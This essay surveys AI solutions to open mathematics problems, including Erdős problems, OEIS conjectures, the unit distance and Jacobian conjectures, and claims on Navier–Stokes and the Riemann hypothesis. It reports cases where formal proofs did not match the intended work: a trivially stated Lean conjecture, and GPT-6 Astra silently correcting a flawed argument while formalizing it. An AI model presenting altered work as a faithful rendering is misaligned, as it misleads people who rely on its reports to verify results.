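The researchers later found that a much simpler system, in which Gemini wrote proofs and Lean reported the errors, also solved all nine, though it cost more on the hardest. They tested it only on those nine, so nobody knows whether it would have solved others among the 353.

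### Conjectures about whole-number sequences

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database whose contributors often add conjectures to their entries. AlphaProof Nexus resolved 44 of them, or 9%. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, turned the same 492 into a benchmark and gave general-purpose models a few standard tools, such as a command line and Lean:

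| System | Conjectures attempted | Spending cap for each | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 492 | not comparable | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 492 | $50 | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 492 | $50 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 | $50 | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 chosen at random | $200 | 44% |

These rates are much higher than those for the Erdős problems, partly because of how the conjectures were selected. Tsoukalas and colleagues started with 2,649 and asked Gemini to choose 500 that were interesting but not famous and looked suitable for automated proof. They then dropped eight for technical reasons. A 30% success rate on this set therefore can't be applied to open problems in general, or even to the rest of the OEIS.

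Adamczewski thinks most of the conjectures had received little attention. For 47% of them, the sequence's database entry lists no links or references. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the set, and few people can have worked through them all.

Some of the solutions are evidence that the problems had been neglected. In 2015, Sun made a conjecture about writing numbers as the sum of two counts of primes. One part was that only 1, 4 and 6 can be written in the required form in exactly one way. An AI system disproved this by showing that 51,156 can also be written in only one way. Finding this counterexample requires checking fewer than a million pairs of numbers, which an ordinary computer can do quickly, so probably nobody had searched that far.

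Other solutions needed an idea, such as the AI system's proof of a 2019 conjecture by Felix Fröhlich. He conjectured that 43 is the largest number that uses at most two different digits in every base from 3 up to one less than the number itself. The proof checks the numbers from 44 to 288 by computer, then shows that any larger number has three different digits in one of four bases at or just below its square root. The run cost about $5.

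At least one of the successes did not prove the intended conjecture. N. J. A. Sloane, the founder of the OEIS, had conjectured that two sequences are the same apart from a shift. The Lean version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the "proof" took one step. Adamczewski warns that some other statements are probably wrong in the same way, and he did not recheck them. He did run the best model's proofs through a second checking program, which lowered the model's score only from 147 to 144, but such a program can't check whether a Lean statement matches the intended conjecture.

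Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs cost an average of $10 per conjecture, or about $1,500 in total. Most failed runs ended at the $50 cap, so the 345 failures cost about $17,000. Including the failures, each solution cost around $127, which is still less than a mathematician would charge for a day's work.

Giving the models 476,000 mathematics papers to search did not raise their scores. For the Erdős problems, by contrast, many of the answers were in the literature. Perhaps little had been published about these conjectures, or the models had already learned the useful papers in training.

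### Claims without a full count

OpenAI has attempted many more problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the company released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had produced from about 4,000 attempted problems. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, equal to about 9% of the number of problems attempted. This is not a success rate either, because about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, and a family of results need not correspond to one solved problem. The figure also depends on how OpenAI chose the problems.

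Jin and colleagues' survey of preprints covers many more people but relies on what they say about their own work. They described 510 of the 717 named open problems (71%) as fully resolved, 93 as partly resolved and 103 as still open, while 11 were unclear. The 71% is high largely because mathematicians seldom write papers about problems on which they made no progress.

Of the 329 problems with a known year of origin, the 36 from 2026 had been open for less than eight months, so people had had little time to try them. The 92 from before 2000 include the unit distance conjecture, but also questions that few people outside a small field would recognise.

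The list of older problems also needs checking. Besides the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, it contains the Grothendieck vanishing theorem, marked as proved and dated 1977, although Alexander Grothendieck proved it in the 1950s.

### Neglect and ability

The strongest evidence that these problems were neglected is that many had already been answered without anyone connecting the answer to the question. If specialists had worked hard on a problem, they would probably have found a published solution or noticed that the question was misstated. Feng and colleagues believe the right expert could easily have settled any of the open questions that Aletheia answered, except possibly problem 1051.

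Nobody had brought the right expert to each of the 700 problems. If a suitable specialist had spent one eight-hour day on each, the work would have taken 5,600 hours, or nearly three years for one person working full time. No single mathematician knows enough to do it well, since the problems range over number theory, geometry, set theory and other fields. Aletheia attempted all of them in a week. Its answers were mostly wrong, but being able to make a reasonable attempt at so many different questions is a real capability, even when each question is easy for the right expert.

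The OEIS conjectures are stronger evidence of ability, because the models had to produce complete proofs that Lean would accept. They did so hundreds of times, for a few dollars each. Many mathematicians could have found some of these proofs, but few would have spent days on a conjecture that hardly anyone was waiting to see settled.

A human baseline would show more clearly how much of the success came from the AI's ability and how much from the problems being easy. Someone could draw 50 problems at random from one of these lists and pay specialists to spend a day on each. If the specialists solved ten, the AI results would mostly show that nobody had tried the problems before. If they solved none, the same results would be much more impressive. None of these studies included such a test, so they can't separate the two explanations.

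### Did success rates fall as the easier problems ran out?

The published success rate on the Erdős problems appears to have risen, from new solutions to 0.6% of the problems in December 2025 to 2.5% of the statements in Tsoukalas and colleagues' study a few months later. If AI systems solve the easiest problems first, the same system should do worse on what remains, but the two studies used different systems, budgets, problems and rules for counting a success. *From Solvers to Research* cautions against comparisons like this one, which treat different kinds of mathematical achievement as steps on a single scale.

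The two studies show that Aletheia left problems on the list that another AI system could solve. None of the seven problems AlphaProof Nexus succeeded on is among the 13 that Aletheia addressed. Aletheia had attempted every problem then marked open, so it had probably failed on most of the seven.

The OEIS results allow a better comparison because the 492 conjectures stayed the same. AlphaProof Nexus, which used a model released in February 2026, resolved 9% of them, and a model released in May resolved 30%. The rise must therefore come from the models and the way the researchers ran them. These results can't show whether easy problems are running out, because Adamczewski's models started again from the full list.

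In Adamczewski's data, returns on spending fell quickly within a single run. Each tenfold increase in spending raised the share of conjectures resolved by about ten percentage points, which matches the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt's model predicts. Raising the budget from $5 to $50 per conjecture costs at most $45 more for each one and resolves about another 10% of the list. Raising it from $50 to $500 would cost up to $450 more for the same gain, if the trend continued.

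These data can't show whether success rates on open problems have fallen over time. To find out, someone would have to run the same system, with the same budget, on the problems that were open in late 2025 and again on those still open a year later, and publish every failure. The system would also have to be old, because a newer model may have been trained on the solutions.

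## What do AI solutions to well-studied problems show?

Neglect cannot explain every AI success of 2026, because specialists had worked hard on some of the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom name three Erdős problems solved by AI systems that were famous in their fields and had led to many papers and partial results: numbers 90 (the unit distance problem), 146 and 183. People clearly spent a great deal of time on problems like these, but it is much less clear how much of that time went into approaches that could have worked.

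### Problem 1196

A *primitive set* is a set of whole numbers greater than 1 in which no number divides another. For example, {6, 10, 15} is primitive, but {3, 5, 15} is not, because 3 divides 15. Erdős gave every primitive set a score, the sum of 1/(a × ln a) over the numbers a in the set. The set of all prime numbers has a score of about 1.64, and Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician now at Stanford, proved in his 2022 doctoral thesis that this is the highest possible. Problem 1196 is Erdős's guess that the highest possible score falls to 1 as the smallest number in the set grows.

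Lichtman tried to solve the problem and got stuck, like everyone before him, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. His failure is stronger evidence of difficulty than most people's would be, because he had settled the closely related question about primes. In April 2026, Liam Price, who didn't know the problem's history, gave it to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt and got a proof. The proof was so badly written that an expert had to work out what it meant, but Lichtman and Tao have since shortened it.

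Tao says that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard sequence of moves and collectively took "a slight wrong turn at move one". He now thinks the problem was perhaps easier than expected. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) explains that people had started from Erdős's own framing, which used probability theory. The model took a different route and reached a proof in less than a page. The proof relies on a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply to this type of question.

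If Tao is right, the effective effort was much smaller than the total, because each new person mostly repeated the opening that had failed before. His account is partly hindsight, but specialists could check his claim about the standard opening against earlier papers.

The total is also uncertain. Physics World says that mathematicians had worked on the problem for 60 years, but that is the problem's age, and neither article estimates the hours spent on it. Thomas Bloom's list had only 1,105 problems at the end of October 2025, so problem 1196 must have been added less than six months before GPT-5.4 Pro solved it. Before it was listed, probably few people outside the study of primitive sets had come across it.

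### The unit distance problem

Far more people had tried the unit distance problem, which is about pairs of points on a plane that are exactly one unit apart. The four corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while the four corners of two unit equilateral triangles that share a side give five.

If neighbouring points in Erdős's square grid are one unit apart, each point away from the edge is one unit from four others, which makes about 2n pairs for n points. Shrinking the grid so that a more common distance becomes the unit gives more pairs. A point far enough from the edge has 12 others exactly 5 grid steps away, 4 along the grid lines and 8 more because 3² + 4² = 5², and 36 others exactly 65 steps away. Choosing 65 steps as the unit therefore gives about 18n pairs once the grid is large enough.

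With ever larger distances of this kind, the number of pairs grows like n to the power 1 + c/log log n, where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The proven upper limit, about n to the power 4/3, allowed far more pairs, about 100 million for a million points.

Each direction in the grid corresponds to a complex number of length 1. For example, the step of 3 across and 4 up has length 5, so its direction corresponds to (3 + 4i)/5. This direction exists because 5, which is prime among the whole numbers, factors as (2 + i)(2 − i) when i is allowed. Erdős got more directions by using more primes in the same number system.

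OpenAI's model kept the set of primes fixed and moved to larger and larger number systems. In suitable systems, the same primes split into more and more factors, which combine to give exponentially many numbers of length 1. The construction places points in a high-dimensional space, then projects them onto the plane by keeping only one complex coordinate of each. Two points that differ by one of the numbers of length 1 stay one unit apart.

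The number of pairs then grows at least as fast as n to the power 1 + ε, for a fixed ε above zero. In the simplified version by Alon and colleagues, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The factor n^ε reaches 2 only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits, so nobody could have noticed the effect by drawing points or running a computer search on small sets. Will Sawin soon found a better construction with the same approach, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*.

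The proof also needs infinitely many number systems that stay well behaved as they grow. Golod and Shafarevich proved in 1964 that such systems exist. Mathematicians who worked on the problem between 1946 and 1964 therefore had little chance of finding this counterexample.

### Why people missed the counterexample

Noga Alon writes that the AI did what "lots of excellent human researchers tried and failed to do". Thomas Bloom accepts that people tried hard, but thinks they mostly tried to prove the conjecture. Erdős consistently believed it was true, and each decade that passed without anyone improving on his grid seemed to support him.

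Progress on a related problem also made the unit distance conjecture seem more likely to be true. The conjecture says that no single distance can occur much more than n times among n points. If so, the roughly n²/2 pairs of points must include at least about n/2 different distances, up to a slowly growing factor. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had proved a bound of this kind by other means, and Timothy Gowers says this led him to expect that someone would eventually prove the conjecture. His belief was reasonable, because proving a consequence of a conjecture gives some evidence for the conjecture, but it discouraged him from looking for a counterexample.

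Bloom thinks that one good mathematician would have had to do all of the following:

- spend significant time on the problem
- seriously try to disprove it, despite Erdős's belief
- think that other number systems were worth a long exploration
- know class field theory, the branch of number theory that supplies the infinite towers of number systems, well enough to see that existing theorems would finish the proof.

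If one specialist in ten met each of the four conditions independently, one in 10,000 would meet all four. These numbers are invented, and the conditions are unlikely to be independent, since someone who wants to explore number systems probably knows the theory behind them. Still, a field can contain thousands of people who have thought about a problem and nobody who meets all the conditions for solving it.

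Jacob Tsimerman's attempt at a counterexample came close, but he used number fields of bounded degree, so the number systems did not keep getting larger. He thought of letting the degree grow, but he describes this as "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and frequently doesn't work. He also had many choices to make, such as how large the primes and the set of points should be. He worked on the problem only briefly, so he mainly lacked time and a reason to continue.

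A longer search might also have discouraged him. Sawin explains that the most natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose another number system and let the set of points grow within it. Every choice of system gives Erdős's bound again, so a mathematician who did the calculation would see no sign that the choice mattered and could sensibly stop there.

Arul Shankar, who studied the model's reasoning, reports that a significant majority of it went into trying to build a counterexample. The model moved quickly through a wide range of ideas until it reached the crucial one, then worked that out methodically. One passage describes the enormous degree as a possible source of counterexamples, "not just an annoyance". Tsimerman had stopped close to this point, but the model continued.

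Daniel Litt gives two general reasons why a well-known problem might have a fairly short solution. People may have fixed on a wrong belief or a poor approach, or the solution may need ideas from an area they don't know. Both explanations fit this case. He thinks they should make mathematicians uncomfortable, because they imply that the field has missed some good work because of specialisation.

Litt believes such problems have been rare, though he suspects quite a few more are about to turn up. His older examples include the finite-field version of the Kakeya conjecture, which Zeev Dvir proved with a short argument. He also notes that the best autonomous AI results have come from running systems over whole lists of problems. If a list contains a few famous problems with accessible solutions, an AI system is most likely to solve those. The famous problems that AI has solved are therefore probably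 easier than famous problems in general.

Bloom and Gowers were both less impressed when they learned that the result was a disproof. Gowers had misunderstood a call with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI and spent an evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture, which he thought would have required a major new idea. He found it easier to imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he doesn't claim this happened. Bloom notes that the disproof introduces no powerful new geometric tools, as a proof probably would have. Their reaction reflects how they compare disproofs with proofs, and Gowers would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, without hesitation.

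### Could the assembled experts have found it?

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the expertise of Alon and colleagues would have found the counterexample if it had spent about as much time searching as its members later spent reading and thinking about the model's solution.

She also concedes that nobody had a particular reason to look for a counterexample or to assemble such a group, and that the experts might not have agreed to work on it. Her scenario removes most of the obstacles on Bloom's list, because the group has time, knows which answer to look for and includes experts in class field theory. Asking the group for a counterexample also gives it the first hint in Gowers's measure of difficulty, and inviting number theorists nearly gives it the second, so the group only has to find the construction.

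If Wood is right, the model's advantage came more from sustained effort in an unpopular direction than from technical skill that people lacked. That is still useful, because someone has to choose among thousands of conjectures and decide which beliefs to doubt. Gowers says the model had no human help after receiving the problem. But OpenAI did not publish its prompts, and according to Smithsonian magazine, it released a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original output. So outsiders cannot check whether the wording of the problem encouraged the model to look for a counterexample.

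Some evidence suggests that the experts had the necessary skill. Sawin simplified the argument so that it needed only one ordinary prime, and he, Bloom and their colleagues soon used similar techniques to settle another of Erdős's questions, the sum-product conjecture. Bloom, who had already thought about that conjecture quite a bit, told New Scientist that people are willing to try harder once they know that something might be possible. His remark also weakens Wood's claim, because her group would not have known that a counterexample existed. Tsimerman gave up even though he had the right background and aim.

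Nobody can run her experiment now, because the paper's authors have read the proof and almost any number theorist would have heard that the conjecture is false. It would have been easy to arrange before the announcement, since neither Wood nor Shankar had come across the problem.

Someone could still test the general idea on twenty other conjectures that most experts believe. For each one, a mixed group would spend a fixed number of hours looking for a counterexample before any AI system tried. If several groups succeeded, Wood's claim would look much more plausible. If none did, the result would be harder to interpret, because all twenty conjectures might be true.

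### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture is older than the unit distance conjecture. Ott-Heinrich Keller posed it in 1939, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, refuted it in three dimensions on 19 July 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom note that he credits the discovery to work with the company's model Claude Fable 5.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that take a list of n numbers to another list of n numbers using only polynomials. The *Jacobian determinant* of a map measures how much the map stretches volumes near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be reversed near every point. The conjecture says that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, a single polynomial map reverses the original map everywhere. This is true for n = 1, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line.

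*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives Alpöge's map, which takes (x, y, z) to the following three values:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map has a Jacobian determinant of −2 everywhere, but it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). An inverse would have to send that one point back to all three, which is impossible.

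Anyone who knows school algebra can check this. At the second point, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The first value is (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The second value is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The determinant takes longer to expand by hand, but a computer algebra program can do it quickly.

Finding the map is far harder than checking it. A polynomial of degree 7 in three variables, like the first one above, can have up to 120 terms. There are about 10³⁶ ways to choose which terms appear, even before choosing their coefficients, so a blind search would be hopeless.

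People had worked on the conjecture for 87 years, and Arno van den Essen published a book about it in 2000. Nobody seems to have estimated how they divided their time between trying to prove it and trying to disprove it. Some looked for counterexamples, and in 1994 Sergey Pinchuk found one to a related conjecture about real numbers. But much of the work concerned the case of two variables, including a well-known result from 1983 that covers polynomials of degree up to 100. The two-variable case is still open, so Alpöge's map doesn't show that this work was aimed at a false statement. The work also had little chance of revealing a counterexample that needs three variables.

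Mathematicians understood the example quickly. Gallagher produced an infinite family of counterexamples the next day, and three days later Speyer explained them geometrically, as a map that sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) extended this idea to every higher dimension. Another paper, by van den Essen (2026), is titled *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The speed of this work suggests that specialists could have found the necessary ideas, though these mathematicians all had a working example to start from.

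### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite within a finite time, which mathematicians call a *blowup*.

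OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims a blowup in a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth external force. Any flow can satisfy the equations if the force is defined as whatever is left over, so the difficulty is to keep the force smooth while the speed grows without limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treated it as an open question whether a forced blowup meets the terms of the problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official description gives four versions of the problem, and the two that assert a breakdown allow a smooth force. OpenAI says it proved both.

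OpenAI avoided the one-sided search that had held back work on the unit distance conjecture by assigning some groups of AI agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down, or "blow up". The search for a blowup therefore didn't depend on an agent first going against a popular belief. After the system solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.

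The proof also took an enormous effort. The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once and had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, and the agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Nobody knows how to convert agent-hours into human hours, but the result shows what the model can do with a very large budget, not what it can do in a single attempt.

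The problem may also have become easier shortly before OpenAI tried it. Scientific American describes preparatory work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa over the previous few years. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had independently found a forced blowup for the equations without viscosity. OpenAI started its effort after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. It later traced the rumour to Alpöge and Buckmaster. Decades of failed attempts can make a problem look harder than it is when recent papers have supplied new tools, and a rumour of success gives people a reason to keep trying.

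The latest evidence supports the theorem more strongly than it supports the written proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), GPT-6 Astra produced a Lean version in 17 hours, which gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof does not match OpenAI's paper. One lemma in the paper uses four extra derivatives to control a quantity, while the closest Lean result needs five. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a substantially different argument.

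A small example shows how Lean can accept a proof even when the argument it was meant to formalize is wrong. GPT-6 Astra was given a flawed proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof incorrectly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

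Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, early November 2026) reported that Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore very probably correct, but the written argument still needs peer review. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

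On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a paper claiming a blowup with no external force. This separate result has weaker support so far. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released.

### When the effort was all of one kind

Years of failed attempts to prove a conjecture make it less likely that an easy proof exists. They also make it more likely that the conjecture is false, but they give almost no evidence about how hard a counterexample would be to find.

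Suppose specialists initially give a conjecture a 90% chance of being true. They think settling it is equally likely to take 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 hours of work, whether it is true or false, with a constant chance of success per hour. They then spend 57,000 hours looking for a proof and 3,000 looking for a counterexample, and find neither. These invented figures roughly match the earlier estimate for the unit distance problem.

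By Bayes' rule, the chance that the conjecture is false rises from 10% to 17%. Another 1,000 hours of work would have a 0.4% chance of finding a proof, or a 0.7% chance of finding a counterexample. The search for a counterexample is almost twice as likely to succeed even though the conjecture is still probably true, so specialists would be making a mistake if they always worked on the more likely answer.

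The same assumptions show how strong a disproof by AI is as evidence of capability. The table compares a weak system, whose attempt is equivalent to 100 hours of human work, with a strong system, whose attempt is equivalent to 10,000 hours. The conjecture is assumed to be false, and both systems look for a counterexample.

| Hours people had spent looking for a counterexample | Chance that the weak system succeeds | Chance that the strong system succeeds | Evidence for the strong system |
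|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 43% | 16 to 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.48% | 22% | 47 to 1 |
| 60,000 | 0.045% | 4.2% | 95 to 1 |

If only 3,000 of the 60,000 hours went into looking for a counterexample, the evidence from a success is half as strong as it would be if all of them had. Counting the full 60,000 hours overstates the evidence, but dismissing the result because most people looked in the wrong direction would be a larger mistake. If those 3,000 hours mostly repeated one dead end, such as the natural generalisation that Sawin describes, the middle row also overstates the evidence, and the true ratio is between 16 and 47.

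When hundreds of specialists have worked on a problem, its statement is unlikely to contain an obvious mistake, and a solution is unlikely to have been in print for decades. Those were the usual explanations for AI solutions to problems on the lists of neglected problems. An easy solution by the standard methods is also unlikely. But the specialists' effort is weak evidence against a solution that begins with an unusual first step or needs a theorem from another field.

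Even a famous problem can have too few people working on its most promising approach. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. A committee of five physicists accepted the result in November after checking that the Lean version matched the problem, though its members do not claim to fully understand the written proof. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says he believes "ten Balabans" would have finished the work by the 1990s. He saw great complexity in Balaban's programme but no obvious obstacle.

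Misdirected effort is a poor explanation for why the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, went unproved for so long, because most mathematicians believed it and it turned out to be true. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had developed with an internal version of Claude. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the next day two organisations behind Lean and its standard library certified the statement and the proof.

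The successful approach may still have been one that few people had tried. The formal proof runs to about 17 million lines, and Alpöge admits that he does not yet fully understand it. Until specialists can explain its main ideas, nobody can tell whether it depends on a short step that they had overlooked, as with problem 1196, or on a long argument that they could not have produced.

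## What do benchmarks of seriously attempted problems show?

Solutions to famous problems show the best that AI systems have done, but not how often the systems fail. Tao complains that people often don't disclose failures, costs, human help or how much of a solution was already in earlier papers. He also warns that people sometimes confuse whether AI can do research mathematics with whether they want it to.

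Unreported failures can hide very large differences in success rate. Suppose two companies each announce 20 solved problems, but one attempted 25 problems and the other 4,000. Their success rates are 80% and 0.5%. If someone publishes the list of problems before the attempts begin, everyone can count the unsolved ones. If the organisers also set the same spending limit for every problem, readers can work out the cost per success, including the money spent on failures.

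A fixed list of problems doesn't by itself rule out human help or reliance on earlier papers, so Adamczewski and Bloom run every model without human guidance and use open problems so that a model can't simply repeat a published solution. A model can still combine known results, which they accept can be legitimate research. They also complain that nobody had systematically compared different models on the same open problems.

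### Asking mathematicians how much effort a problem has had

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announced the benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026 with a pilot set of 14 problems. By 31 July the set had grown to 50. Working mathematicians propose problems that they know from their own research and would like to see solved. Solving each one requires producing an object that a program can check, such as a polynomial with a particular property.

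Epoch AI asked the contributors how many mathematicians had made a serious attempt at their problem, and the answers ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. It also asked how long the mathematician best suited to the problem would need to work on it full time for an even chance of solving it. Those answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

Contributors generally stressed that the time estimates might be no better than noise, but Epoch AI believes that such a wide range still gives some information. That seems right for the shortest and longest estimates. The shortest, 1–4 weeks, is 40–160 hours at 40 hours a week, and the longest, 3–10 years, is 6,000–20,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year. Their midpoints on a logarithmic scale differ by a factor of about 140, so even if the short estimate were ten times too short and the long one ten times too long, the second problem would still need slightly more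 time. But a problem estimated at six months may actually need less time than one estimated at one month.

The number of mathematicians is probably more reliable, because specialists often know who else has tried. Converting it to effort requires guessing how many hours each person spent. At 100 hours per serious attempt, the figure used earlier for unpublished work, the answers imply totals between 200 and 10,000 hours. Even the highest total is below the low estimate of 13,000 hours for the unit distance problem, though 100 hours is probably too little for a problem that people have returned to over many years. The mathematicians may also have all tried the same approach, so the effective effort could be much smaller.

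### Significance and checkable answers

Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers according to how significant a solution would be:

- *Moderately interesting*: the problem is at least ten years old, at least two independent teams have worked on it, and it has links to broader questions, but no large research programme treats it as a priority.
- *Solid result*: a strong researcher in the area would be happy to produce work of this standard regularly, though few people outside the subfield would pay attention.
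- *Major advance*: a typical mathematician in a broad area such as number theory would probably take the time to understand at least the outline of the solution.
- *Breakthrough*: a typical mathematician in any area would want to know about the solution, which could be one of the best results of the year.

Only the lowest tier mentions how much work people have done, so a higher tier doesn't guarantee a harder problem.

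The need for checkable answers restricts what the benchmark covers. A program can confirm that a proposed object has the right properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Dan Romik, one of the three mathematicians on the benchmark's editorial board, gives the example that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would have met the format's requirements, but a proof would not. The problems tend to ask for constructions and counterexamples, mostly in combinatorics and number theory, and Epoch AI concedes that AI may be especially good at questions like these.

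Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40% of the 50 problems, or 5 to 20, are unsolvable, so a system that solved 30 might have solved every solvable one. For the pilot, Epoch AI wanted contributors to be at least 80% confident that their problem was solvable, but many were very unsure when they gave a figure between 50 and 80%. Epoch AI has since dropped one problem because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed.

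### Solutions at every tier

In January, GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier versions of the problems with known answers, but they showed little promise on the open ones. Sometimes a model recognised that a problem was open and gave up. By October, AI had contributed to solutions in all four tiers:

| Problem | Tier | How it was solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey-style problem on hypergraphs | Moderately interesting | GPT-5.4 Pro found a construction |
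| Absolute Galois group of the 2-adic numbers | Solid result | AI models proposed answers, and two mathematicians produced a full proof |
| Polynomial for the Mathieu group M23 | Major advance | People and AI worked together |
| Core in committee elections | Major advance | Three researchers worked with GPT-6 Astra |
| Irrationality of ζ(5) | Breakthrough | People and AI worked together |

Epoch AI has also provisionally credited AI with constructing a Hadamard matrix of order 668.

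These solutions show real progress since January, because Epoch AI and its contributors had rated the problems before anyone solved them, but they don't give a success rate. Epoch AI hoped the benchmark would provide "something of a 'denominator'" for AI results, but it retires each problem once someone solves it and doesn't publish percentage scores for individual systems. In June it also stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website. Outsiders can try the problems as often as they like without reporting failures, so Tao's complaint about unreported failures still partly applies.

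Two of the solutions were also in a form that the checking programs could not have accepted. In the election problem, each voter approves some candidates, and the voters choose a committee of a fixed size. A committee is in the *core* if no group of voters could use its proportional share of the seats to elect candidates whom every member prefers. The benchmark asked for an election in which no committee is in the core, but according to Epoch AI's *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, the solution proves that no such election exists.

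The other problem is to prove that ζ(5), the sum 1 + 1/2⁵ + 1/3⁵ + ..., is *irrational*, meaning that it cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers. Roger Apéry proved this for the corresponding sum with cubes in 1979, and the benchmark called for a proof of the same type, which a program could test numerically. Epoch AI's *Apéry-Style Irrationality Proofs via Linear Recurrences* reports that the actual proof took a different form. Epoch AI sensibly counted both problems as solved, but people had to judge the proofs to decide this.

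The 2-adic problem also required more than passing the check. The task is to find a compact description of a group of symmetries in a number system where closeness depends on divisibility by 2. AI systems gave answers that passed, but Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of ℚ₂* explains that for this problem and some others, the check provides strong evidence but not proof. High Learning Rate's newsletter *FrontierMath Gets a Full Proof, AMD Opens the Training Pipeline* (2026) reports that Epoch AI marked the problem as solved after David Roe and David Turturean completed a full proof. When Roe submitted the problem, he suggested that the main difficulty was probably a messy answer, and if he was right, solving it may have required patience more than a new idea.

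### The hypergraph problem

The first problem that AI solved on this benchmark has both effort estimates on record. It concerns *hypergraphs*, which are networks where an edge can join any number of points. The problem is to find the largest number of points a hypergraph can have if every point lies in some edge and, for any selection of edges, at most n points lie in exactly one of the selected edges.

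For n = 2, three points are possible. With the edges {1, 2} and {2, 3}, choosing either edge alone gives a count of 2. Choosing both also gives 2, because point 2 lies in both edges and doesn't count. Mathematicians had a formula for building larger examples, and the benchmark problem was to find an algorithm that beat it by a constant factor.

The problem came from Will Brian of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, he and Paul Larson stated the conjecture in a 2019 paper but could not solve it then or in several later attempts. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* gives Brian's estimates that about ten mathematicians knew the problem well, 5–10 had seriously tried it, and an expert would need 1–3 months to solve it. So most of the few people who knew the problem well had probably tried it.

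Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained the first solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Brian had wondered whether the same approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out. Epoch AI then gave six other models four attempts each in a standard set-up. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each succeeded twice and Claude Opus 4.6 once, while the three older models failed every time. If the two groups had been equally good, all five successes would have gone to the newer group only about 2% of the time.

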